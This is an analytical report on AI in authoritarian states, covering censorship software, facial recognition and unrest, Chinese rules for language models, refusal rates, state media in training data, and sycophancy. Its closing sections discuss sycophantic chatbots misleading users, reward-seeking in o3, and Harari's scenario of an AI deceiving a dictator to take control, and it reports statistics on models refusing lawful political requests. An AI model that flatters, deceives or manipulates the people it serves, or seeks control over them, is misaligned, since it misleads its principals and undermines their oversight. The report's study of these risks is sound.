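In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) examined an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company developed and sells. They used several real-world datasets to compare its decisions with those of conventional human-led censorship. They also tested whether disguised keywords disrupted the system and whether it treated calls for collective action differently from other political threats.

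They found that the human and automated decisions differed notably. This fits Yang's argument but doesn't confirm it. The software may have lacked examples of forbidden speech, but the company may also have given it different rules from those the human censors followed, and human censors probably disagree among themselves. Isolating the effect of repression requires comparing systems trained on more and less repressed speech, as Yang did.

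Cao and colleagues conclude that the system's main strength is sorting information and profiling users on a large scale, rather than imitating human censors. A program can be poor at judging individual posts and still be good at finding people who often write critical ones. If it recognises only 30 per cent of critical posts, someone who writes one has a 70 per cent chance of escaping notice. For someone who writes 20, the chance that all of them escape is 0.7^20, or less than one in a thousand.

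This calculation assumes that the software has an independent chance of recognising each post. If a user always uses the same pun and the software doesn't recognise it, it will miss all 20 posts. If the software also wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless posts, someone who writes 1,000 of them will collect about ten flags, more than the six expected from the critic's 20 posts. The operator therefore has to decide how many flags, or what proportion of flagged posts, makes a person suspicious.

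Law says that human reviewers still make the final judgement on ambiguous posts. He also describes InterSecLab's analysis of leaked material about the surveillance systems that China exports. In these systems, software flags suspicious users and network traffic, and human analysts review the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity.

Law doubts that AI has made the whole censorship system much cheaper. A Taiwanese defence institute estimated that China spent about 1,332 billion yuan on maintaining stability in 2019, compared with an official military budget of 1,190 billion. The estimate covers domestic security in general, not censorship alone.

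### Ten threats in a million people

A system's sensitivity depends on its threshold, the score above which it flags a case. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that choosing a threshold puts every autocrat in a "calibration dilemma". If it is low, the system flags many harmless people, who may turn against the government, but if it is high, the system misses real opponents.

Since March 2022 the Chinese government has required large platforms to file details with regulators of any recommendation software that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and to update the filing when the software changes. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as evidence of a continuing struggle over how much error the government can tolerate. The evidence is indirect, because the rule covers software that chooses what users see, while police systems have different operators and purposes.

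Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and judges 99 per cent of people correctly. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also wrongly flag 1 per cent of the others, or about 10,000 people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand will be a real threat.

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that better AI can't remove the dilemma because no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. The arithmetic is correct, but its result depends on the error rate. The table uses the same million people and ten threats and varies only the share of harmless people the system flags.

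| Harmless people wrongly flagged | False flags | Share of all flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 91% |

In the last row, there are no longer many false alarms, even though threats are as rare as before. Rarity alone therefore doesn't prove that mass prediction must fail. The argument also depends on the error rate staying high, and the distorted data give several reasons to expect that.

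Software needs examples of both harmless and dangerous people, and fear makes the two groups harder to tell apart. If loyal citizens and secret opponents post the same slogans, no program can separate them by their slogans. People also change their behaviour when they learn what the system detects, for instance by leaving their phones at home, so a model trained on their earlier behaviour makes new mistakes.

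Even if the police had an excellent system, they would struggle to prove that it was excellent. A program that wrongly flags one harmless person in a million has a 37 per cent chance of making no mistakes in a test on a million harmless people. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below one in a million, the police would have to test the program on about three million harmless people without a single false flag. Somebody would first have to establish that those people were harmless, and detaining the people a system flags, as in Xinjiang, prevents anyone from finding out whether they would have done harm.

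Some threats may also be impossible to predict from any data. If protests spread as Kuran describes, a woman who joins one may not have known the day before that she would. Even if the police had known her every thought, they could not have predicted that she would join unless they also knew what thousands of others would do.

These reasons make an error rate of one in a million implausible for software that has to guess at political intentions, but they don't show that it can't do better than 1 per cent. A government might also manage with a fairly inaccurate system. If an officer can investigate 20 people a day, 10,000 false flags would take 500 working days, or about a year for two officers. If the software scanned everyone again each week and wrongly flagged 10,000 new people, the city would need about a hundred officers. That would be expensive but not obviously impossible, provided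 that an officer can find out who is harmless.

A second check can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless people, only 100 of the 10,000 who failed the first check would fail both. But if the second program uses the same cautious posts, it will wrongly flag many of the same people. A neighbour's report might be more independent, but the neighbour might also have made it to look loyal.

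The dilemma also assumes that false alarms hurt the ruler. In the 99 per cent example, each flagged person has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a threat, which is roughly enough for officials to act if they would rather seize a thousand innocent people than miss one attacker. A government that expects little backlash from a minority it already controls, as in Xinjiang, can set a very low threshold and accept the false alarms.

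A reputation for seeing everything can make up for some of the system's errors. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. People who believe that AI monitors them will censor themselves even if nobody reads their posts. This gives the government obedience with little effort, but it worsens the dictator's dilemma. If people see the system make obvious mistakes, they may become bolder all at once.

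### The dispute over whether AI favours autocrats

The historian Yuval Harari argued the opposite in 2018. Twentieth-century dictatorships gathered information in one place but couldn't process it well, which left them at a disadvantage to societies where many people made decisions separately. AI can process enormous amounts of information and often improves with more of it, so Harari suggested that central control might become a "decisive advantage" in this century.

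Farrell and colleagues replied in *Spirals of Delusion* that officials falsify figures to help their careers, and that software can't remove this motive. AI can also add biases. When hiring software in a democracy discriminates against a group, its members can complain publicly and perhaps get the software changed. In an autocracy, rulers may not see the same bias. Farrell later said the article made "plausibility claims", and he welcomed Yang's experiment because it tested a similar argument against data.

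*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) had already shown that software links words such as "democracy" with different adjectives depending on whether it learns from Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, or from Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. This shows that censorship affects what software learns, but not that the difference hurts the government. A censor might be content with software that reproduces the official view of democracy. Yang's experiment goes further because it measures how well AI performs a task the government wants done.

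There is also evidence that citizens reveal a good deal online. In the economics publication ProMarket, Qin and co-authors describe using 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 to study protests and strikes. With a simple count of keywords, they could predict 545 large events a day in advance with what they call excellent accuracy. People planning a strike had to tell one another about it, so they couldn't keep all their intentions private.

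This is a serious but limited counterexample to the idea that self-censored speech is useless. Qin and co-authors measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a real event gets a higher score than a non-event. AUROC can be high even if most alarms are false, because non-events are so much more common. The posts are also more than a decade old, and users have since had time to learn what is dangerous to write and to move their plans to private chats.

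A government may not need very good information about public opinion to stay in power. A reader of Farrell's post pointed out that the Communist Party has ruled since 1949 with the help of local officials' reports and informants who listen to their neighbours. The party also has a cohesive elite and close ties to the army, while its opponents are scattered. If these are the main reasons for its survival, a weakness in its censorship software won't bring it down. Gehlbach and colleagues' model supports this view, since its most repressive rulers survive without knowing what people think.

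Other arguments for AI's usefulness concern the people who serve the ruler. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Rory Truex quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei argues that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be, but AI would have no such limits. Wang Yongzhi, who released thousands of detainees in Yarkand, may be an example of such a person, if he acted out of conscience. An automated system would have given him less opportunity to release them.

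In an interview with Truex, the political scientist Margaret Roberts says that a government could also rely less on self-interested human informants if machines collected its information. That would remove some false reporting to superiors, as the air monitors did. But people still choose what the machines measure and can change the results, as officials in Zhengzhou did with the health codes. Jennifer Pan, who studied the leaked J. Prefecture emails discussed above, doubts in the same interview that anyone yet knows whether AI will make it easier to sort through information. The models that read text for the government also produce vast amounts of new text for it to read.

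Yang's dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, presents evidence that authoritarian politics both enhance and limit AI's usefulness for repression.

### Weather, unrest and facial recognition

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) has the strongest evidence that AI helps the Chinese government keep order. It combines 9,267 news records of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with local police contracts to buy facial-recognition technology.

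One study found that police buy more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. This makes the technology's effects hard to measure, because the places with the most of it are often the places with the most trouble, and a simple comparison could wrongly suggest that it causes unrest.

Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which police can't control. They took 18 measurements from the nearest weather station, such as rain, wind and visibility, and used a statistical method to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest on days when there was unrest somewhere else in China. They then tested whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where the police already owned more facial recognition.

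An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much places differ) in the stock of police AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Favourable weather that would otherwise have brought eight extra incidents would then have brought six. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone had no such effect, which suggests that recognising people matters more than filming them.

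The places that bought AI might have been calmer for another reason, such as better local government. To check this, Beraja and colleagues looked at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and public banks. Those purchases didn't weaken the effect of the weather on unrest, and neither did a prefecture's past unrest. After police departments bought AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires had desk jobs.

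The study still has weaknesses. Prefectures did not receive the technology at random, and the basic estimate for AI without cameras is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, though it is significant at the 5 per cent level after adjusting for population differences. In average weather, larger stocks of AI and cameras together were associated with more unrest, perhaps because police buy both where they expect trouble.

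The records of unrest come from news reports. Only about a quarter concern protests, and the rest concern demands, such as calls for a change of policy, or threats, such as a threatened boycott. If police with better surveillance also frightened witnesses away from reporters, the number of recorded incidents would fall even if the real number didn't. Beraja and colleagues reply that the authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest, that Radio Free Asia's records give similar totals, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats. These points make censorship by the media authorities an unlikely explanation, but they are weaker evidence against the possibility that witnesses kept quiet.

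The researchers think some of the Chinese state's power to coerce people comes from AI, but they don't think the country's political stability rests mainly on it. They also found that the government's purchases benefited the industry. Two years after a company won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products, some of them for ordinary commercial customers. The purchases therefore pay for technology that the government may later use to increase its control.

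### Faces and opinions

Yang found that repression makes AI worse at censoring, while Beraja and colleagues found that AI helps suppress unrest. Both findings can be right because they concern different kinds of software, which need different information.

Face recognition software compares a picture from a camera with photographs of people the police have already identified. A woman who hides her opinions out of fear still has the same face, so her identity photograph remains accurate. An officer can check the name the software gives by stopping her and looking at her identity card. The police can therefore reliably find and correct mistakes, if they choose to.

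A program that looks for hidden opponents has to infer what people think from what they say and do, with no independent record of their opinions to check against. They control both, so a suspect who is asked whether she is loyal will say yes even if she isn't.

Face recognition can also produce many false alarms when few of the people scanned are wanted. Suppose the police compare a million passers-by with a list of 1,000 wanted people, which takes a billion comparisons. If one comparison in a million produces a false match, the software will raise 1,000 false alarms. Officers can resolve most of these by checking identity cards, but someone wrongly flagged for disloyalty may have no way to prove that the software was wrong.

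Anastasopoulos and Lian accept this distinction. They say AI works well for identifying known individuals in controlled settings and filtering predictable content, but much less well for picking out unknown opponents among millions of people. In Moscow in 2019, the metro's surveillance system did what its operators wanted when it identified Nikolay Glukhin, an activist who had demonstrated alone. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023.

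Successful face recognition can make it even harder for a ruler to discover people's opinions. When cameras can identify protesters, showing what Kuran calls a private preference becomes riskier. Some people who would have protested stay at home, so there are fewer incidents, as Beraja and colleagues found. But the ruler then knows less about how many people are angry, because a lack of protest could mean that people are satisfied or that the cameras have deterred them. A program built to predict unrest also has fewer examples to learn from.

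Identifying protesters is also less effective when a great many people protest together, because police can't arrest everyone the cameras recognise. Iran installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, yet women kept appearing in public without the required coverings. In January 2026 the country's largest protests since 1979 spread to all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* makes a similar point about China, where protests over land seizures, unpaid wages and pollution continue, and anger at the lockdowns grew for months in 2022 despite heavy censorship.

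### Better government or better repression

A ruler who learned what his people wanted might govern them better. He could repair a polluting plant before residents blocked the road, or dismiss a police chief whose officers tortured suspects. Residents also benefited from the automatic air monitors. Beraja and colleagues cite researchers who argue that Beijing can learn from news of local unrest what local officials keep from it. A ruler who can tell his few enemies from everyone else also has less reason to punish thousands of harmless people.

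A ruler who knows more may need to concede less. Suppose a factory owes its workers 50 million yuan and they are preparing to strike. The government could pay them or detain the organisers. If it doesn't know who the organisers are, it has to detain 1,000 workers at 100,000 yuan each, or 100 million in all, so paying the wages is cheaper. If software identifies the ten organisers, detaining them costs only 1 million. That means 990 fewer detentions, but the workers don't get their wages.

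Pan tells Truex that technology already lets governments target repression much more precisely than in the past, and that this makes the repression harder to see. Far fewer people find out when ten organisers quietly disappear than when the police detain a stadium full of their colleagues. This weakens the backlash that Anastasopoulos and Lian's dilemma depends on.

*Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026) notes that rulers need credible information to manage threats from elites. A ruler who knows which minister is plotting against him can prevent a coup. That might spare the country a civil war or prolong a brutal government, so whether his knowledge does good depends on what would have replaced him.

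Information about conditions has different uses from information about particular people. A government that knows 3,000 workers in a county haven't received their wages is better able to pay them, but the names of those who organised a meeting would mainly help it to stop the next one. A ruler who wanted honest answers could collect totals without names, as the communist regimes tried to do with their secret polls.

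A single message often contains information about both a problem and the person reporting it. A worker who writes online that her employer hasn't paid her reveals a local abuse and also identifies herself as someone who complains. The government can promise to use only the first fact, but she has no independent court to enforce the promise. If she doesn't believe it, she will write something milder or nothing at all. Better software can't solve this, because she is afraid of what the ruler might do with an accurate reading of her post.

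There is more evidence about repression than about reform. Beraja and colleagues show that police bought facial recognition after unrest, but they didn't measure whether local governments also dealt with the grievances that had caused the unrest.

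## Language models as advisers and clerks to the state

Besides sorting existing material, as censorship software and face recognition do, a language model can write the report an official sends to his superior and answer the superior's questions about it. Chinese government offices began adopting such models widely in early 2025, weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

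In February 2025 the city of Hangzhou announced that DeepSeek's R1 was helping to process data in its "City Brain", a system that combines information from across the city. Ryan, Allen and colleagues found in *The party's AI* (2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, that many police bureaus made similar announcements that year. Police in Weiyuan county, Gansu province, wrote that their system could analyse suspects' movements. Fujian's prison administration uses DeepSeek to connect prisoners' characteristics, communications and family backgrounds with their risk assessments. A compulsory drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan uses it to analyse inmates' psychological state and warn staff of abnormal emotions, which gives inmates who find out about it good reason to sound calm whatever they feel.

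In 2022 the Supreme People's Court ordered every Chinese court to develop an AI system by 2025, and stressed that AI would assist judges and never make rulings. Ryan and colleagues report that Beijing is also pushing courts to let AI recommend judgments and sentences. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so if a model were trained on their records, its training data would contain hardly any failed prosecutions. The model might predict judges' decisions very well but still be useless for identifying innocent defendants.

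Announcements like these are better evidence that an office wants to be seen using AI than of how much it uses it. Officials also have a reason to exaggerate, because in August 2025 the central government called for the newest AI devices and programs to be in use across more than 70 per cent of key areas of the economy and government by 2027. Ryan and colleagues think generative AI, which produces text and images, is still at a fairly early stage in city surveillance systems. A December 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Peking University describes government "agents", which carry out tasks by themselves, as moving from trials towards large-scale use.

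### Reports that software writes and reads

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* with the state planning agency in October 2025. They list 13 government uses for the models, including answering the public's questions, assisting law enforcement, drafting documents and assessing whether policies have worked. To assess a policy, a model would analyse public feedback, economic indicators and how satisfied people seem to be. Officials and citizens have falsified all of these in the cases described so far. The regulator also wants datasets that "objectively reflect" how well the government is performing, but telling officials to be objective doesn't protect those who report unfavourable figures.

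County governments should normally use the models provided by the level above them instead of building their own. A county may therefore write a report with the same model the province uses to read it.

A county official might inspect nine dykes, find a crack in one, and enter this into a drafting tool, which produces three pages in the style of earlier reports. At the provincial office, a model then reduces 80 county reports to a single page. If both steps go well, the province learns about the crack. But if earlier reports seldom mentioned defects, the draft may play the crack down, and the summary may then leave it out as a minor exception. The province would be misinformed even though nobody had lied. A long, detailed report also used to be some sign that its author had done some work, but the tool could produce an equally convincing one for an official who never visited the dykes.

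This example is an inference from how the models learn, and the guidelines deal with somewhat different dangers. The regulator tells departments to avoid "digital formalism", such as chasing novelty, forcing people to use a system and asking repeatedly for the same data. It also wants them to label model-written text and guard against "hallucinations", or invented facts, for instance by having people check the output or comparing several models. Comparing models is unlikely to reveal something they have all learned to leave out, and the models that officials may use for drafting have all been through the same political screening.

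### How political rules enter a model

A company must register a generative AI service with the regulator before offering it to the Chinese public. Companies had registered 611 services and 306 apps by November 2025, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. Government departments may use only registered models to draft documents and answer routine questions.

Rules from 2023 ban content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, and require these services to uphold "core socialist values". These phrases are too vague to train a model on, so a national standard described by Ryan and colleagues converts them into numbers.

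| Stage | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Exclude any source with more than 5% "illegal or undesirable" content |
| Checking the data | Examine at least 4,000 items from each collection by hand; 96% must pass |
| Testing the model | Keep at least 2,000 test questions in 31 risk categories; 90% of answers in a random test of 1,000 must be acceptable |
| Forbidden questions | Refuse at least 95% |
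| Permitted questions | Refuse fewer than 5% |

The first rule can remove far more than forbidden content. Suppose a local web forum has 100,000 posts and 6,000 of them break the rules. The developer would have to exclude the whole forum, including 94,000 harmless posts about potholes and late buses. A party newspaper would easily meet the rule. A model trained on the remaining text would contain more information about what the government announced than about how residents experienced it.

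A university laboratory and a state standards institute published test questions in 2024 to show developers what the categories mean. The questions that count as violating socialist values include "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" and one about how citizens can legally criticise government policy.

The limit on refusing permitted questions shows that Beijing doesn't want models that refuse everything. But a developer probably has more to fear from one forbidden answer that spreads online than from many needless refusals. Chinese engineers told the news outlet Initium Media that the work resembled Whac-a-Mole, because trainers must keep guessing which euphemisms users will try next. Baidu's Ernie Bot ended the conversation when somebody asked it to draw a yellow bear in a red shirt, a veiled reference to Xi Jinping.

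### Questions the models refuse

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They chose topics that the Chinese government had censored on social media, events from Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations. These are the refusal rates for questions in Chinese:

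| Model | Questions refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% |
| Five American models (2023 and 2025) | 0–3% |

A user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. Pan and Xu also counted answers that were completely inaccurate, meaning they left out the main facts. DeepSeek had the highest rate, about 22 per cent, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models they scored. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. BaiChuan refused the most questions but had one of the lowest rates of complete inaccuracy among the Chinese models, about 8 per cent. An official who didn't know the facts might therefore be safer with BaiChuan than with a model that refuses less often.

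Besides regulation, the cause might be that Chinese models learned from different texts, or that their developers had less money and skill. To test whether the texts were responsible, Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. The models refused somewhat less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed a great deal on 30 questions about less sensitive topics, though a general lack of skill would have affected those questions too.

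ChatGLM, which refused the least of the Chinese models, was also the only one whose tested version came out before the 2023 rules took effect. That fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, although ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate. Pan and Xu say their study can't prove that regulation was the cause.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with a more precise method. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as drafting a statement or organising a petition. Each request came in three versions, identical except for the names of the cities and the word for the government. In English, the models refused this share of the requests:

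| Where the request is set | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. The activity was the same, so general caution can't explain the difference. The American models were also more cautious about China, so part of the pattern doesn't depend on Chinese regulation.

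Chinese officials will mostly write in Chinese. In that language, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was only about 20 percentage points, compared with 62 in English. One reason is that the models often evaded a request without openly refusing it, which they did for 23 per cent of political requests in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. Counting evasions as refusals widened the Chinese-language gap, but it remained smaller than the English one.

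Research on Chinese censorship has found that the authorities tolerate much criticism, from which they learn about local abuses, and concentrate on preventing people from organising. The models made this distinction less sharply, refusing 60 per cent of requests to organise people and 42 per cent of requests that only criticised the government. Liu and colleagues conclude that such a model suppresses criticism that would have helped the ruler.

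That seems plausible but goes beyond what the experiment showed. A villager whose chatbot won't help her write a complaint can still write it herself, and nobody has measured how many people give up. The loss would be greater if citizens came to depend on chatbots for dealing with the government, a use the guidelines encourage.

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found refusals and omissions everywhere, mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience. A government that uses its own country's models will therefore tend to get answers with gaps about the country it governs.

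### State media in the training data

A model can also pick up a government's views even if no censor intervenes. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this in six studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026). They first searched CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training models, for five-word sequences that matched Chinese state media or articles the state had coordinated. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of the collection, about 41 times as many as matched Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24 per cent among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

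Text can be in a collection without having much effect, so the researchers also tested what models had memorised. Given the first half of distinctive state-media phrases, commercial models completed 3 to 10 per cent of them correctly, a rate at least as high as for phrases from ordinary web pages.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an American model with 13 billion parameters, on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the training had made no difference. This is the best evidence that the articles cause the bias, because the two versions differed only in the extra training. However, Llama 2 is old and fairly small,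 and a developer of a large commercial model mixes state media with far more text of other kinds.

The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers in Chinese and English. Nine people, who didn't know which language an answer had come from, judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3 per cent of cases. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that the American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus showed this pattern. Across 37 countries with one dominant language, models' answers in the local language were also more favourable to the government where the press was less free. These comparisons can't show that state media caused the difference, since languages differ in many other ways. When members of the team repeated the tests on newer models, the main results held.

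If a language model has been trained on a ruler's own newspapers, its answers about his policy may be a version of what those papers have already printed. If he repeats an answer in a speech, the papers will report it, and the next model may learn from those reports. Nobody has shown this whole loop in a real government, but each step is ordinary practice. A foreign model could have the same problem, because the newspapers' text is in public collections that developers anywhere can use.

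### Can the model be frank with an official?

A model that refuses to tell the public something may still have the information. Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four did so without refusing, and 95 per cent of the time they correctly recognised criticism that didn't call for organising people, a distinction they ignored when deciding what to refuse. Similarly, when Ryan and colleagues showed Chinese models photographs of protests and other sensitive subjects, some models left out the sensitive details, and their written reasoning mentioned a need for caution or for following content guidelines.

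Some censorship happens outside the model, in filters that a government department could switch off. But Ryan and colleagues also saw refusals from copies of Chinese models hosted by American companies, which suggests that some censorship is built into the models. Removing it requires more training or direct changes to a model's internal workings. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a "feature", or pattern of internal activity, in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that its researchers link to alignment with the Chinese government. The researchers wrote 30 neutral questions, on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and press freedom, to measure how much the feature affects the answers. If developers can adjust such features reliably, they could give officials a franker version of a public model.

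That would bring back knowledge that training has suppressed, but not knowledge the model never had. If the developer excluded the forum with 6,000 forbidden posts from the training data, an official who asks what the forum's users complained about will get a guess. To learn the answer, he would need a model that can search the forum.

The guidelines leave room for internal versions. Departments may train specialised models on their own data, for law enforcement or market forecasts, and models on classified systems come under separate secrecy rules. A two-tier arrangement would have a precedent, since the communist regimes that Dimitrov studied had their news agencies print one version of events for the public and another for leaders. But the guidelines also tell departments to decide which questions their models should refuse, and to draw on the news media's experience of content review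 when they approve training data. Officials can therefore expect some of the restrictions that the public faces, at least on ordinary government networks.

An official may also censor himself. The guidelines require departments to verify users' identities, keep logs and audit them regularly, which is sensible protection against leaks and misuse. But an official who wants to know whether one of the leader's popular policies has failed has to type the question into a system that records his name, and if he is afraid to do that, even a frank model can't help him.

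*DeepSeek for healthcare*, a medical paper, reports that DeepSeek gave highly biased accounts of SARS, the early handling of Covid-19 and air pollution in northern China. The paper warns that similar models might distort the results if officials used them to analyse health data. This is possible, but the experiments tested how DeepSeek describes past events, which is a different task from adding up new cases. Researchers could test the risk directly by using Liu and colleagues' method. They would give a model the same table of infections twice, once with the names of Chinese cities and once with foreign ones, and check whether it warned of an outbreak equally often.

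### Rules that a regime can't write down

In *Nexus* (2024), Harari argues that dictatorships will find it hard to tell AI what they want. The Russian constitution guarantees freedom of speech and bans censorship. Russians know not to rely on this, but a chatbot required to uphold Russian law and values might apply the text literally and criticise the government for violating it. Its engineers would have to instruct it not to take the constitution at face value and never to mention the difference between the text and reality. In this report's terms, the regime risks a specification failure because an accurate specification would be too embarrassing to write.

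Developers train models mostly on examples and ratings, which can teach a practice without justifying it. If they trained models only on a country's official principles, contradictions between those principles and the state's practice would be a serious problem. China's constitution, for example, promises citizens freedom of assembly and demonstration, yet the published test questions classify planning a peaceful demonstration as a violation. A model can learn to refuse such questions without anyone explaining the contradiction.

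When asked about the petition, Kimi declined to help but assured the user that Chinese citizens have the right to express their opinions in accordance with the law. Harari expected computers to be bad at this sort of doublespeak, but Kimi's answer shows how well it can work. The published questions also show that a regime can write down much of what it forbids.

Harari's argument holds up better on exactly where the boundary lies, because the Chinese models had learned from examples which subjects were dangerous but not always why. They refused 54 per cent of requests to organise people in support of the government, although the activity was lawful and peaceful. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions praising Mao Zedong stand nearby.

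Training an adviser for the ruler himself would be even harder. The existing training examples show what the public may hear. An honest adviser would also need examples in which a leader asks about the harvest and the right answer is that the official figure is false. Someone would have to write those examples and someone else would have to approve them, and few officials would want their name attached to either task.

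### Flattery without lies

Even a model with no political restrictions may tell a ruler what he wants to hear, because training on people's ratings tends to reward agreement. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to test whether sycophancy could mislead someone who reasons perfectly.

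In one model of chatbot sycophancy, a user is unsure which of two claims is true. She tells the chatbot what she currently thinks, and it replies with a piece of evidence. She updates her belief by the laws of probability, and the exchange repeats. An impartial chatbot picks one of two available facts at random. A sycophantic one gives whatever evidence will most support the opinion she has just expressed, and may invent it. Each reply is selected only to please her in that round, with no longer-term aim of convincing her of anything.

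Their numbers can be applied to a ruler who wonders whether the harvest was good. Each fact has a 60 per cent chance of being favourable if the harvest was good and a 40 per cent chance if it was bad. He starts out undecided and believes his adviser is impartial. One favourable fact multiplies his odds of a good harvest by 1.5, so twelve in a row raise them to about 130 to 1, or more than 99 per cent certainty.

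Suppose the harvest was bad and the adviser flatters the ruler but never lies. Two facts are available each day, and the adviser reports a favourable one if there is one. Each fact has a 60 per cent chance of being unfavourable, so both are unfavourable on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of days, and the adviser has good news to report on the other 64 per cent. The ruler would expect good news on only 60 per cent of days even after a good harvest. If he keeps saying that the harvest was good, the adviser's true reports will make him more and more certain that it was.

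Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that always flattered and could invent facts. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot. Allowing only true statements reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, as one would expect from the harvest example.

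Warning the user also helped only in part. When between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, a user who knew the chatbot might be flattering her, and tried to work out how often, was still misled more often than a user with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 per cent the danger fell because the flattery became obvious. A warned user found flattery harder to detect when the chatbot told only the truth, and she was misled more often than when it invented facts.

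As a rough guide to real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues that measured sycophancy at 50 to 70 per cent in several leading models. Developers have since replaced those models, so the figure may not apply to current ones. If the simulation is right, though, a moderate improvement might not help a wary user, because she would notice the sycophancy of a model that flatters her 70 per cent of the time but might trust one that does so 40 per cent of the time.

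Applying this to rulers is an inference, because Chandra and colleagues mention yes-men and King Lear but simulated only one user talking to one chatbot about one question. A real ruler has other sources, and may also be far less rational than the simulated user. He is worse off in one respect, because the simulated user has to tell the chatbot her opinion before it can flatter her, whereas his opinions are in the newspapers and probably in the training data. Moscow similarly gave KGB officers the answer along with the question.

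### One ruler and many checks

Harari's other argument in *Nexus* is that an AI would find it easier to take control of a dictatorship than of a democracy, because in a dictatorship it might need to manipulate only one suspicious man. He recalls the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what reached him. Harari imagines a security system that wakes a dictator at night to report that his defence minister is about to kill him, and asks for permission to strike first. The dictator must either believe the system, which gives it control over him, or risk being killed by morning.

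If a false report has a 20 per cent chance of fooling any one person, it will fool a ruler who decides alone 20 per cent of the time. If five people have to agree and each checks the report separately, it will fool all of them only about once in 3,000 attempts (0.2^5). But if all five ask the same model whether the report is true, they may all be fooled together, and the chance rises back towards 20 per cent. The independence of its checks therefore protects a government, and a democracy whose ministers, judges and journalists all relied on one model would lose some of that protection.

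Harari's night-time scenario also requires a system that deliberately deceives its ruler. The o3 experiments on reward-seeking showed that present training can produce systems that pursue something other than their principal's goals, but they did not show a system planning to take over a state. A sycophantic model could help to destroy an innocent minister with no aim beyond agreeing with its user. If the ruler tells it that he suspects the minister, it may respond with a selection of true facts that make the minister look guilty.

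People could also use the system to manipulate the ruler. The modern counterpart of Sejanus might be whoever writes the model's instructions or chooses the documents it can search. A ruler reading the model's summary could not tell who had shaped it, just as the depositors in Zhengzhou could not tell who had turned their codes red. He might also trust the summary more than he would trust the person who shaped it.

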